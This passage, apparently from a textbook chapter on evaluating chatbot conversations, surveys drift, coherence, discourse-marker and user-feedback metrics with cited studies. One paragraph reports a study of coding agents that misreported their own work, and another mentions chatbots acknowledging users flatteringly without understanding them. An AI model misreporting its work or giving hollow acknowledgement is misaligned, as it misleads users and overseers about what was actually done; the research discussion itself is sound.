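Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019) tested how well neighbour similarity agrees with human ratings in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*. Five English speakers rated chatbot responses in 150 dialogues from Reddit and 150 from film subtitles. The Pearson correlation between the ratings and a response's similarity to the previous message was 0.18 to 0.29 on Reddit and 0.32 to 0.40 on subtitles, depending on the embeddings. Including the message before that lowered all six correlations. Similarity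 to the previous message was therefore weakly related to quality, and these dialogues were too short to test drift.

### Topic labels, depth and breadth

A topic classifier is trained on labelled examples and gives each turn a label, such as music or politics, from a fixed list. A topic model learns from unlabelled text by finding words that tend to occur in the same texts, and it represents each topic as a set of probabilities over the vocabulary. In a collection of support chats, one topic might give high probabilities to "refund", "charge" and "card", and another to "password" and "login". The model describes each text as a mixture, say 80% of one topic and 20% of the other, so drift appears as a change in the mixture. A person still has to interpret each topic, and a five-word message contains too little text to estimate its mixture reliably.

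Guo, Metallinou and colleagues (2018), in *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, used topic classifiers to study tens of thousands of conversations from the Alexa Prize competition. Each classifier averages the embeddings of the words in a message, and a small neural network turns the average into a probability for each topic. They trained one classifier on about 5 million questions and another on about 750,000 queries to Amazon's Alexa assistant, then used the result with the higher confidence for each message.

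On new Alexa queries, the second version chose the right topic from 26 options 77% of the time. Its accuracy was 65% excluding small talk such as "thanks", and only 42% on literature queries. Nobody had labelled the competition's conversations by topic, so the classifiers' accuracy on those is unknown.

Guo and colleagues defined two measures from the labels. A sub-conversation is a run of at least two consecutive exchanges on one topic, where an exchange is a user's message and the chatbot's reply. Topic depth is the average length of a conversation's m sub-conversations:

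depth = (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₘ) / m

Topic breadth is the number of different topics with at least one sub-conversation. In one example, a user and a chatbot discuss music, mainly Bob Dylan, for three exchanges, and then the user asks to talk about politics. The conversation has a depth of 3 and a breadth of 1, because a single exchange about politics is too short to count as a sub-conversation.

They averaged the measures for each of the 15 competing chatbots and compared them with the chatbots' average user ratings. Users had rated, from 1 to 5 stars, whether they would like to chat with the same chatbot again.

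| Measure | Spearman correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|
| Topic depth | 0.71 |
| Length of the whole conversation | 0.58 |
| Topic breadth | 0.51 |
| How evenly a chatbot's conversations cover the topics | 0.29 |
| Share of incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies, as marked by people | −0.72 |

Topic depth correlated with the ratings almost as strongly as human-marked errors did. But with 15 chatbots, the true correlation for depth could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, so we can't conclude that depth is a better guide than length. Enjoyment may also lead to depth, rather than the reverse, since people who enjoy a conversation tend to stay on the subject. In that case, depth would still be a useful sign of satisfaction, but making a chatbot stick to its topics wouldn't necessarily make people more satisfied.

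Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, in *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, analysed the same competition and found a similar correlation for depth, 0.73. Median conversation duration had a slightly higher correlation, 0.81. Their measures of variety had correlations of 0.07 for the number of different topic words, 0.24 for coverage of subject areas and 0.37 for topic frequency, none distinguishable from chance. To measure coherence itself, they relied on people, who marked hundreds of thousands of replies.

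All these correlations are at the system level. Guo and colleagues compared only averages because individual ratings of the same chatbot varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 stars. The results therefore don't justify using depth to score a single conversation.

They also come from social chat, where a long conversation is usually welcome. The billing conversation has a depth of 3 because the customer had to ask three times. If B1 had solved the problem, the conversation might have ended after one exchange, with no sub-conversation.

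User ratings can also miss problems that topic measures detect. Guo and colleagues took the two most informative words in each message as its topic words and counted how often each chatbot reused them. One of the six top-ranked chatbots used each topic word about 21 times on average, while the others used theirs 6 to 12 times. It used only 904 different topic words, compared with at least 1,944 for each of the others. Yet its average rating of 3.13 was slightly higher than the 3.06 of a chatbot with 3,022 topic words. Guo and colleagues suggest that most users talked to any one chatbot only a few times and so had little chance to notice the repetition.

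### Coherence as entailment

A chatbot can contradict itself without changing the subject. In an example from Dziri and colleagues, a chatbot mentions its three cats and later says it has none when the user asks how many it has. Both replies are about cats, so topic labels don't change and embedding similarity may stay high.

Dziri and colleagues tried to detect such cases with natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one text entails another (the second must be true if the first is), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, "I was charged twice in March" entails "I was charged in March", contradicts "I was never charged in March", and is neutral towards "I pay by card". For a conversation, the first text is the context and the second is the response.

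This test would reject most good answers if applied strictly, because a useful answer adds information that doesn't follow from the question. For example, the billing customer's messages don't entail that refunds take five to seven days. Dziri and colleagues avoided the problem by using looser labels in their 1.1 million training pairs. They labelled a person's actual next reply as entailment, and a random reply or a generic one such as "I don't know" as neutral. For contradictions, they used strings of random words from the conversation and some real contradictions from a general collection of sentence pairs.

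In this training data, "entailment" roughly means "a plausible next reply", and "contradiction" is often the label for a nonsensical reply. The method is similar to training a relevance model on random wrong replies, with a third category added.

A version of BERT trained this way matched labels based on the human ratings 55% of the time on the Reddit dialogues and 50% on the subtitle dialogues. Random guessing among the three labels would match 33% of the time. People gave the highest ratings to replies that BERT had labelled as entailment, followed by contradictions and then neutral replies. Dziri and colleagues explain that the model often labelled off-topic replies as neutral, and people disliked those. A developer who assumed that "contradiction" was the worst label would thus rank the contradictory and neutral replies in the wrong order. The test also used ratings of general quality,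 so it doesn't show how often the model would catch the chatbot with the cats.

### Models that represent a conversation as a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE*, use keywords as nodes. Their metric extracts keywords from the context and the response and joins each context keyword to each response keyword. The weight of an edge depends on ConceptNet, a large database of everyday relations between words:

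weight = 1 / number of links on the shortest path between the two words

If "charge" is two links from "refund" and five from "museum", the weights are 0.5 and 0.2. A neural network then combines the keywords' embeddings, giving closely linked words more influence on one another. It joins the result to BERT's embedding of the full text and produces a score between 0 and 1. In training, the true reply must score at least 0.1 higher than a wrong reply that resembles it.

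GRADE scores one response at a time, although Huang and colleagues call it a coherence metric. It gives higher scores to responses whose keywords are close to those in the context. In the billing conversation, B1 repeats "March" and "subscription" from U1, so it could score well without answering the customer.

*DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) scores an entire conversation using a graph whose nodes are whole turns. The model first gives each turn an embedding that reflects the turns before and after it. Edges then connect turns by the same speaker and turns by different speakers, with separate types for earlier and later turns. Edges between more similar turns have greater weight. The model updates each turn's embedding using the turns connected to it, averages the embeddings and converts the average into a score.

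Zhang and colleagues trained the model on pairs of a real conversation between people and a damaged copy of it. As with the triplet loss, the error reaches zero once the real conversation scores higher than the copy by a set margin, here 1 point. They damaged each copy by either replacing one turn with a turn from another conversation or shuffling one speaker's turns and leaving the other's in order. They didn't shuffle all the turns because such copies are very easy to recognise.

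If B1 and B3 in the billing conversation were swapped, the customer's first message would get the refund instructions straight away, but the objection in U2, "Thanks, but I asked about the double charge", would no longer make much sense. Training on shuffled copies would label the swapped version incoherent, even though its first reply is far more helpful than the original's. The model therefore learns whether turns are in a natural order, which differs from whether the chatbot is helping the customer.

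Zhang and colleagues also note that long conversations often change topic, so for these their model connects each turn only to those within a fixed distance. This keeps unrelated turns from affecting each other directly, but it may make the model less sensitive to gradual drift, as with measures of similarity between neighbouring turns.

In *DEAM*, Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue that shuffled and spliced conversations are too crude, because advanced chatbots rarely produce a completely unrelated turn. They made subtler damaged copies by converting each conversation into a structured representation of its meaning, editing that representation, and converting it back into text. Some edits make a speaker contradict an earlier statement, and others make a pronoun refer to the wrong person or thing. Others replace a word with one from elsewhere in the same conversation, such as "watch"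 with "listen", or remove questions or details so that a speaker seems evasive.

Models that Ghazarian and colleagues trained on shuffled or spliced conversations could not recognise these subtler copies, but a model trained on the subtler copies could recognise shuffled and spliced ones. The first result is unsurprising because the damage was unfamiliar. The second is better evidence that a model learns something general from the subtler examples, though it might partly learn to spot the slightly unnatural wording left by the conversion. The evasive copies most closely resemble the failure in B2.

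### Three recent studies, three kinds of drift

Recent studies of drift seem to disagree about whether conversations with language models stay close to their starting point. They measured different things.

*CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate 15,727 conversations. In each one, a user asks for a short text, such as an email or a tweet, and then for five revisions. "Drift" here means that the user asks for a different style or tone, such as a more casual one.

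In a sample of the conversations, the average similarity was 0.90 between consecutive versions, 0.89 between each version and the first, and 0.85 between the last version and the first. Judging by the number of comparisons, the 0.89 appears to include each first version's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Without those self-comparisons, it would be about 0.87. The wording changed much more. ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order, averaged 0.61 between consecutive versions when the user hadn't asked for a new tone and 0.43 when they had.

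High similarity is expected when a chatbot keeps rewriting the same text, so these figures don't show that chatbots stay on topic in open conversation. Even here, the average last-to-first similarity ranged from 0.91 for business emails to 0.77 for quotes and good wishes, so a threshold that suits one kind of text could raise false alarms on another.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate each other for 20 turns on subjects such as school uniforms and the death penalty. As the debates went on, the turns' embeddings moved further from the opening of the conversation, while the models reused more and more words. Word overlap (ROUGE-L) between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Similarity in meaning between a model's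 consecutive turns stayed flat or fell.

In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ended up thanking and praising each other in almost the same words turn after turn. Once this loop began, neighbour similarity would be high because the turns repeated each other, and anchor similarity would be low because the conversation had left its subject. This combination could help developers find such loops.

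The growing distance from the opening reflects growing agreement between the models as well as a change of subject. Across the debates, an LLM judge's rating of how far each turn agreed with the previous one rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. Embeddings can pick up this shift even if the models are still discussing uniforms. The debates also involved no people, and a person would probably have ended the exchange of compliments much sooner.

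Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measure drift without comparing turns at all. They give the same conversation to two language models and compare the probabilities that the models assign to possible next words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with probabilities p, is the standard, and the model under test has probabilities q. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D = sum over all words y of q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

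If the tested model gives "refund" and "renewal" a probability of 0.5 each, while GPT-4.1 gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If the probabilities are identical, D is 0. Because D measures agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than closeness to a topic, it can be high when the tested model stays on topic but is likely to use different words, and low when both models drift off topic in similar ways.

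In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, including using three bullet points and a formal tone, while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, so this experiment measured drift in simulated users rather than in a chatbot. In both experiments, the drift measure D fluctuated around a certain level instead of growing steadily. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal lowered D by 6% to 12% and raised an LLM judge's average rating of their messages from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

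Dongre and colleagues estimated where drift levels off by fitting a line to its changes from turn to turn:

change in D = a + b × D

The change is zero when D equals −a/b. For the smaller of two Llama models in the rewriting experiment, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the change was zero at a D of 20.4. The researchers interpret a negative b as a sign that something pulls the model back when it has drifted too far.

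That conclusion needs more evidence. If D varied at random around a fixed average, b would be about −1, and the estimate for the larger Llama model was −1.05. Eight turns also provide only seven changes to fit. The results count against steady growth over eight turns, but they don't show that anything pulls the model back or what would happen after 50 turns. Reminders also didn't help in every case, since the estimated level for the larger Llama model rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

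When a user asks for a more casual tone, Kotalawala and colleagues treat a chatbot that adopts it as having done what the user wanted. In the rewriting experiment by Dongre and colleagues, the same behaviour was a failure because the opening instructions required a formal tone on every turn. A similarity score can show that the text changed, but judging the change requires knowing which instruction takes priority.

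### Why drift is a poor guide to quality

Users often change the subject on purpose. In the conversation about Bob Dylan, the user asked to talk about politics and the chatbot changed the subject. Anchor similarity would fall sharply at that point, even though staying on Dylan would have been worse. In the Alexa Prize, chatbots whose conversations covered more topics tended to get higher ratings, which suggests that such cases aren't rare in social chat.

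Conversely, a conversation can be coherent because it is stuck. A chatbot that gives the same reply to every message gets a perfect similarity score when the program compares its replies with one another. The billing conversation would also score well, partly because the chatbot's failures kept the customer on the same subject. If the chatbot had solved the problem at once, the customer might have asked about something else, which would have lowered the score.

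Contradictions cause a third kind of scoring error, because a chatbot that promises a refund and then denies that refunds exist has stayed on topic. These errors make drift scores more useful for choosing conversations to read than for grading them. Developers can read conversations from both ends of the scale, since the chatbot may have changed the subject when similarity is very low or repeated itself when it is very high.

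### Separating the user's drift from the chatbot's

To find out who changed the subject, a program can calculate a separate shift for each speaker:

chatbot's shift = 1 − cos(response, the user message it answers)

user's shift = 1 − cos(user message, the user's previous message)

Suppose a user begins at 0 degrees and the chatbot replies at 0 degrees. The user then moves to 90 degrees and the chatbot follows. The user's shift is 1 and the chatbot's is 0, so the user changed the subject. If the chatbot had moved to 90 degrees first, its shift would have been 1. If the user then followed, the user's shift would also be 1, so the program should attribute the change to whoever moved first.

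Comparing each user message with the same user's previous message matters when the user corrects the chatbot. If the user's first message is at 0 degrees, the chatbot's reply is at 90 and the user's next message is at 0 again, the user's shift is correctly measured as 0. Comparing that last message with the chatbot's reply would give a shift of 1 and wrongly count the correction as drift by the user.

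When the user changes the subject, their new message can become the anchor for later turns. In the Dylan conversation, the program would then compare later replies with the request for politics. It should not reset the anchor when the chatbot changes the subject, because that would hide the drift it is meant to detect.

These calculations show who changed the subject first but not why. The user may have dropped Dylan because the chatbot's description of him was dull. A chatbot can also suggest a new subject, or invite one with "Anything else?", as B2 does. A useful answer can be less similar to a question than a repetition of the question would be, so a moderate shift by the chatbot may only mean that it added information. Developers therefore need to set the threshold using conversations in which people have marked who changed the subject.

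Developers can get stronger evidence from a controlled comparison, in which they give two versions of a chatbot the same stored contexts and compare their next replies. Because the user's messages are identical, any systematic difference in drift comes from the chatbots. Dongre and colleagues reversed this design by keeping the service agent's replies fixed while different models played the customer. Replaying a whole conversation works less well, because the recorded user messages don't change in response to the new replies.

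Ko and Geiping measured a partner's influence by comparing where a model ends up when it talks to a copy of itself with where it ends up when it talks to a different model. Suppose that model A's usual endpoint is (0, 0), model B's is (4, 0), and A ends at (1, 3) when it talks to B. The pull towards B is:

pull = (1×4 + 3×0) / 4² = 0.25

A has moved a quarter of the way towards B, and some distance in an unrelated direction. In the debates, the average pull was 0.59 for Nemotron and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. Ko and Geiping first subtracted the average embedding for each debate topic, so these numbers mostly measure changes in manner rather than subject. They still show that where a chatbot ends up depends on its partner. If one version of a chatbot serves mostly talkative users and another serves people with a single billing question, the difference in average drift between the versions may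 come entirely from the users. Randomly assigning users to the two versions removes that explanation.

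## Discourse markers, feedback phrases and other countable features

Discourse markers are words and phrases, such as "but", "so" or "I mean", that show how a turn relates to what came before. They give a better clue to whether a turn accepts the previous one or objects to it than embeddings, which can show that two turns share a subject but are a poor guide to agreement. Programs can count discourse markers, along with other visible features such as repeated words, complaints and thanks. Counts are easy to check because a reader can see which words produced the score.

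### Counting markers

Four functions matter most in a support chat. Contrast markers ("but", "however") introduce something that goes against what came before, and consequence markers ("so", "therefore") introduce something that follows from it. Acknowledgements ("OK", "I see", "thanks") show that the writer has taken in the last turn. Repair markers ("I mean", "no, I meant") introduce a correction.

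The simplest program has a list of markers for each function and counts the matches, usually per 100 words. Many of the listed words have other uses, so the program can count words that aren't serving that function.

| Text | What the word does | Discourse marker? |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid twice, **so** I want a refund." | Introduces a consequence | Yes |
| "**So** will I get my money back?" | Returns to an open question | Yes |
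| "The app is **so** slow." | Strengthens "slow" | No |
| "**Well**, that isn't what I asked." | Softens a disagreement | Yes |
| "The old version worked **well**." | Describes how it worked | No |

A word list would count all five, though only three are discourse markers. Rules can remove some errors, for example by ignoring "so" before an adjective and counting "well" only at the start of a sentence. But the second rule would wrongly count "Well done", and neither rule distinguishes markers that introduce a consequence from those that return to an open question.

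A classifier can learn these distinctions from sentences in which people have labelled each use. It typically starts from a model such as BERT, which represents "so" with different numbers in "so slow" and "so will I". The classifier then converts those numbers into a probability for each function.

### The markers in the billing conversation

| Turn | Marker or phrase | Function |
|---|---|---|
| U2 | "Thanks" | Acknowledges B1 |
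| U2 | "but" | Contrasts B1 with what the customer wanted |
| U2 | "I asked about" | Repairs the misunderstanding |
| B2 | "Great question!" | Acknowledges U2 |
| U3 | "OK" | Acknowledges B2 |
| U3 | "So" | Returns to the unanswered request |

VADER gave U2 and U3 positive scores, but their markers point to failure. In U2, the user politely accepts the reply and then objects to it with "Thanks, but", and uses "I asked about" to introduce what was missing. In U3, the user sets B2 aside with "OK. So" and returns to the request for a refund.

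The markers in U3 are weaker evidence of failure. A customer who had just received a good answer might use the same markers while making progress, as in "OK. So will it arrive by Friday?" U3 is a sign of failure because it repeats a request from U1, so a program has to compare the message with the customer's earlier ones as well as find the markers.

Both messages have two single-word markers in eight words, or 25 per 100 words, so counts alone would not distinguish the clear objection from the ambiguous message.

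### Labelling what a turn does

Another approach is to label the function of a whole turn, whatever words it uses. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used GPT-4o mini to label turns in English conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A "repair" directly corrects the other side, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", while a "reformulation" puts the same request in other words. Three of the researchers labelled a small sample by hand, and GPT-4o mini's average F1 against their labels was 0.75.

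About 23% of users' turns were repairs or reformulations, compared with 7% in a third collection, where a person played the assistant. The tasks also differed, so the chatbots may not account for the whole gap.

The chatbots also acknowledged users' messages unusually often, which Shaikh and colleagues say gives a false sense of understanding. B2's "Great question!" does this, since the reply that follows ignores the refund request. Acknowledgements are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has identified what the user wants.

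Corrections tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 immediately after another such turn. This may be because one failure leads to the next, but difficult requests would produce the same pattern.

Users sometimes correct a chatbot in a new session rather than in the original conversation. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or correcting an instruction from the previous 30 minutes. A program that scores each conversation separately would not connect the new session to the earlier one.

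Shaikh and colleagues used their labels to predict what users would do next, not how people would rate the conversation. Their results show that users often correct chatbots, but they don't show that counting corrections, let alone uses of "but" or "so", would predict those ratings.

### A relevance score made from countable features

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021), in *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue*, did compare countable features with ratings, though discourse markers were not among them. They measured the following features of a response:

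- Acknowledgement is the share of its content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, excluding very common ones) that have a synonym in the context.
- Relatedness is the average cosine distance between each remaining content word and the most similar word in the context.
- Overlap is the share of its runs of two, three or four words that also occur in the context.
- Grammaticality is 1 minus the number of errors per word, as counted by a grammar checker. A separate neural network judged whether the response sounded acceptable.

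Relatedness was meant to reward new, relevant information. In one example, a speaker asks about hobbies and mentions soccer and badminton. The reply "My hobbies are my hobbies" adds nothing, "Asphalt" adds something irrelevant, and "Yodelling" adds something new and relevant.

The researchers combined some of these features in a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1, as IDK does:

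y = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b))

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the features, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, and b is a constant. The score y ranges from 0 (most relevant) to 1 (least relevant). The model learned its weights from true and random replies, without human ratings. One version used acknowledgement and overlap, and another added relatedness. Neither used grammaticality, since the aim was to predict relevance.

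The test used 1,000 film dialogues. Three people had rated the relevance of the original reply to each dialogue, and three had rated a random reply. The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings for each set of conversations the model was trained on.

| Model | Film dialogue | Twitter | Ubuntu support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement and overlap | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| The same, plus relatedness | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
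| BERT, left unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| BERT, further trained | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference answer, reached only 0.06 on the same test, so the countable features did clearly better. They also worked almost as well after training on tweets or technical support as after training on film dialogue, whereas the further-trained BERT was nearly useless after training on Ubuntu support. But a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in ratings, in a test where half the replies were random. The unchanged BERT did better after training on a different kind of conversation than the countable features did after training on film dialogue.

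Because the features are simple, the researchers could see where the features failed. Relatedness was about the same for true replies as for random ones, so it wasn't measuring what they intended. Acknowledgement separated true replies from random ones better, averaging 0.33 for true replies and 0.15 for random ones in the Ubuntu data. But a program that always answered "I don't know" averaged 0.31, although its median was low.

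Acknowledgement, like similarity to the question, can score the wrong reply higher in the billing conversation. If only repeated words count, four of B2's seven content words ("double", "charge", "subscription" and "renews") appear in the context, compared with about a third of B3's.

### Feedback in the user's next message

Users' reactions are more direct evidence of how well a reply worked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted these reactions into five types and counted each type in 223 English conversations with at least two user messages. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with 25 language models.

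| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted…" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The 101 cases came from 77 conversations, or 35% of the total. U2 would probably count as pointing out an error and correcting it, despite the "Thanks", and U3 as rephrasing.

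Other studies report very different rates. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same five types but labelled every user message after the first. In 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. By contrast, the ChatGPT analysis that Sharma and colleagues cite found feedback in fewer than 4% of conversations.

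Part of the gap comes from the percentages having different denominators. Many conversations contain only one user message, so they can't contain a reaction. The studies also define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the first plot was not good enough. Shaikh and colleagues treat a similar request, "Can you make it longer?", as a follow-up that shows the conversation is advancing. *WildReward* (2026), which extracted about 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat, counts relevant follow-up questions as implicit approval. The same message could therefore lower a chatbot's score in one study and raise it in another.

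Studies also disagree about the balance of praise and complaint. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, complaints and requests for clarification were about ten times as common as praise. But Chatterji and colleagues found more than four positive follow-ups for every negative one in ChatGPT by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Several differences could have contributed. Many LMSYS users were testing language models, the models were older, and the ChatGPT study used an automated satisfaction classifier instead of the five types.

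### How noisy the feedback is

Programs make many mistakes when they look for feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to mark feedback in the conversations they had labelled by hand. It marked 134 passages, 58 of them correctly (43% precision), out of 101 real cases in the hand-labelled set. They then ran it on 334,319 conversations and collected 173,859 examples. If precision stayed the same, about 99,000 of these were not feedback by the researchers' own standard, although they considered many of the mistakes debatable.

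Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o mini, given a new prompt, could detect feedback in conversations. When every conversation ended in a message that contained feedback, it detected 69% of those messages. When it had to label every message in whole conversations, it detected only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Counts made this way can therefore miss most of the feedback.

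Real feedback can also be a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. *WildReward* warns that users may also complain about correct refusals. In the conversations Liu and colleagues examined, refusals made up under 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so they explain few of the complaints there.

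Other feedback expresses a preference. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A language model classified only 47.9% of the feedback in a set of real conversations as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest might help a chatbot adapt to one person, but it doesn't show that the original reply was bad.

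The same study shows that feedback can still contain information that other methods miss. The researchers planted errors in good responses, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only inactive ones. Two language models then revised the responses with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

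With feedback from real conversations, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain because the automated check of whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with a person's judgement (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). In real conversations where, by that check, only the revision written with feedback had solved the problem, an LLM judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. When a judge's scores don't match users' feedback, the judge may therefore be wrong.

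Complaints were also more common where there was independent reason to expect them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studied conversations in which a coding program had misreported its own work. Users were dissatisfied in 40.3% of 849 messages, compared with 17.9% of 849 messages in a comparison sample. Without the messages in which users first challenged the report, the figure was 30.7%, still well above the comparison. One user wrote "still failing in CI", meaning in the automated tests. A sentiment analyser might score "failing" as negative, but "still" shows that the attempted repair hadn't worked.

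Some systems combine such signs into a warning. *TRACE* (2026) gives each sign a weight of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5, multiplies it by the program's confidence that the sign is present, and keeps the highest result. The signs include repair phrases such as "I meant", repeated questions and negative wording. If the result is at least 0.7, the system searches for the cause. A sign with a weight of 0.8 therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.875 to trigger the search. Signs with a weight of 0.5 can't trigger it, however many there are, because the system doesn't add the results together.

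### Users who give no sign

Counting feedback phrases can reveal failures only if users react to them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations. It flagged failures in 63% of them. Among those conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79%, the failure was clearly visible from the user's reaction in only 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

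Most of these conversations had only one user message, so they could not show how the user reacted. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. That is still high, but a language model assigned the labels, and nobody asked the users. The most common label, "the walkaway", covers conversations that end abruptly, and some of those users may have had what they needed.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second result provides little evidence about users, because these test conversations ended with the model's reply.

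### Estimating what the user would say next

The metric FED doesn't need the user to react, because a language model estimates which reactions are likely. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, used DialoGPT, a model that had learned from 147 million conversation-like exchanges on Reddit. For each quality, the researchers wrote a few positive and negative follow-ups. The score is:

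score = sum of ln P(positive follow-up) − sum of ln P(negative follow-up)

P is the probability that DialoGPT assigns to a follow-up, given the conversation so far. Suppose that after some response, ln P is −12 for "Wow! Very interesting." and −15 for "That's really boring." The response's interestingness score is −12 − (−15) = 3, so DialoGPT assigns the praise about 20 times the probability of the complaint (e³ ≈ 20).

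FED could score B3 in the billing conversation even though the customer wrote nothing after it. However, the score depends on what people tend to write on Reddit, where they often react to boring comments but rarely remark that a comment was consistent or relevant.

The results fit this explanation. Mehri and Eskenazi tested four versions of DialoGPT on 124 conversations, some between two people and some between a person and one of two chatbots. The best Spearman correlation with human ratings of single responses was 0.43 for interestingness but only 0.15 for relevance. For overall quality, it was 0.21 for single responses and 0.44 for whole conversations.

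De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, found that negative follow-ups correlated more strongly with ratings than positive ones did, averaging 0.39 and 0.24. Their metric, FULL, uses only five negative follow-ups, including "Not really relevant here" and "What are you trying to say?" Its correlation with ratings was 0.51 for single responses and 0.69 for whole conversations. But the researchers chose the language model and the follow-ups by how well their results matched the ratings in these same conversations, so the correlations would probably be lower on new ones.

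Both tests used casual conversation. Another of FULL's five follow-ups, "You're really boring", would be out of place in a customer support chat about refunds. A version for customer support would need complaints such as "That doesn't answer my question" and a new check against human ratings.

### What the counts miss

A writer can use a discourse marker to present a connection that doesn't hold. For example, a chatbot could write "Your subscription renews monthly. Therefore, you were charged twice in March." The conclusion doesn't follow from the first sentence. Current chatbots produce such connectives easily, so counting them in a chatbot's replies mostly measures its style. Markers in the user's turns are more useful because the user has a reason to object when something is wrong. But many objections, such as "5 more" in the data that Saito and colleagues used, contain no marker.

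Counts also grow with length, since a conversation with 20 user messages offers ten times as many chances to write "but" as one with two. Dividing by the number of messages or words helps, but length can also be a sign of trouble. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that satisfaction fell as programming conversations got longer and turned increasingly to correcting errors. A simple rate can hide this pattern, so a fair comparison must control statistically for length.

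Finally, a marker list built for one group of users may not suit another. In German, "but" can be "aber" or "sondern", and only "sondern" introduces a replacement for something the writer has just denied. In some varieties of Scottish and Australian English, "but" can end a sentence, so a program that looks for an objection after it would find nothing. People also say "well" and "you know" more often than they type them, and a speech transcript without punctuation lacks the comma that helps separate "Well, done that already" from "Well done". Developers therefore need labelled examples from their own users before they can compare marker counts across languages, dialects, or voice and text.

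## Combining the measures into one score, and training a chatbot on it

A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs a single overall score, but each measure covers only one aspect of a conversation. Developers usually combine the measures in a weighted sum, with weights chosen to bring the total as close as possible to human ratings. They can also train a chatbot to raise this total, but the total may then stop agreeing with people's judgments.

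### Why combine measures

A reply can do well on one quality and badly on another. *Predictive Engagement* (Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone says "Not long, because people rush for lunch", and the reply is "The line sure does move fast." A relevance model gave this reply 0.82 out of 1, but people gave it 0.33 for overall quality. A second model, trained to estimate how engaging a reply is, gave it 0.11. The two models' scores average 0.47, which is closer to the human rating than either score alone.

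The researchers repeated this comparison on 600 replies, half generated by a program and half written by people. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings.

| Replies | Relevance | Engagement | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from a program | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 300 from people | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All 600 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Averaging helped on the full set, but within each half it did worse than the better single measure. Many of the program's replies were off topic, so relevance largely determined their ratings. Most of the human replies were relevant, so they differed in how engaging they were. The best weights therefore depend on which faults are common in the replies, and weights that suit an old chatbot may not suit its successor.

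### Fitting the weights by regression

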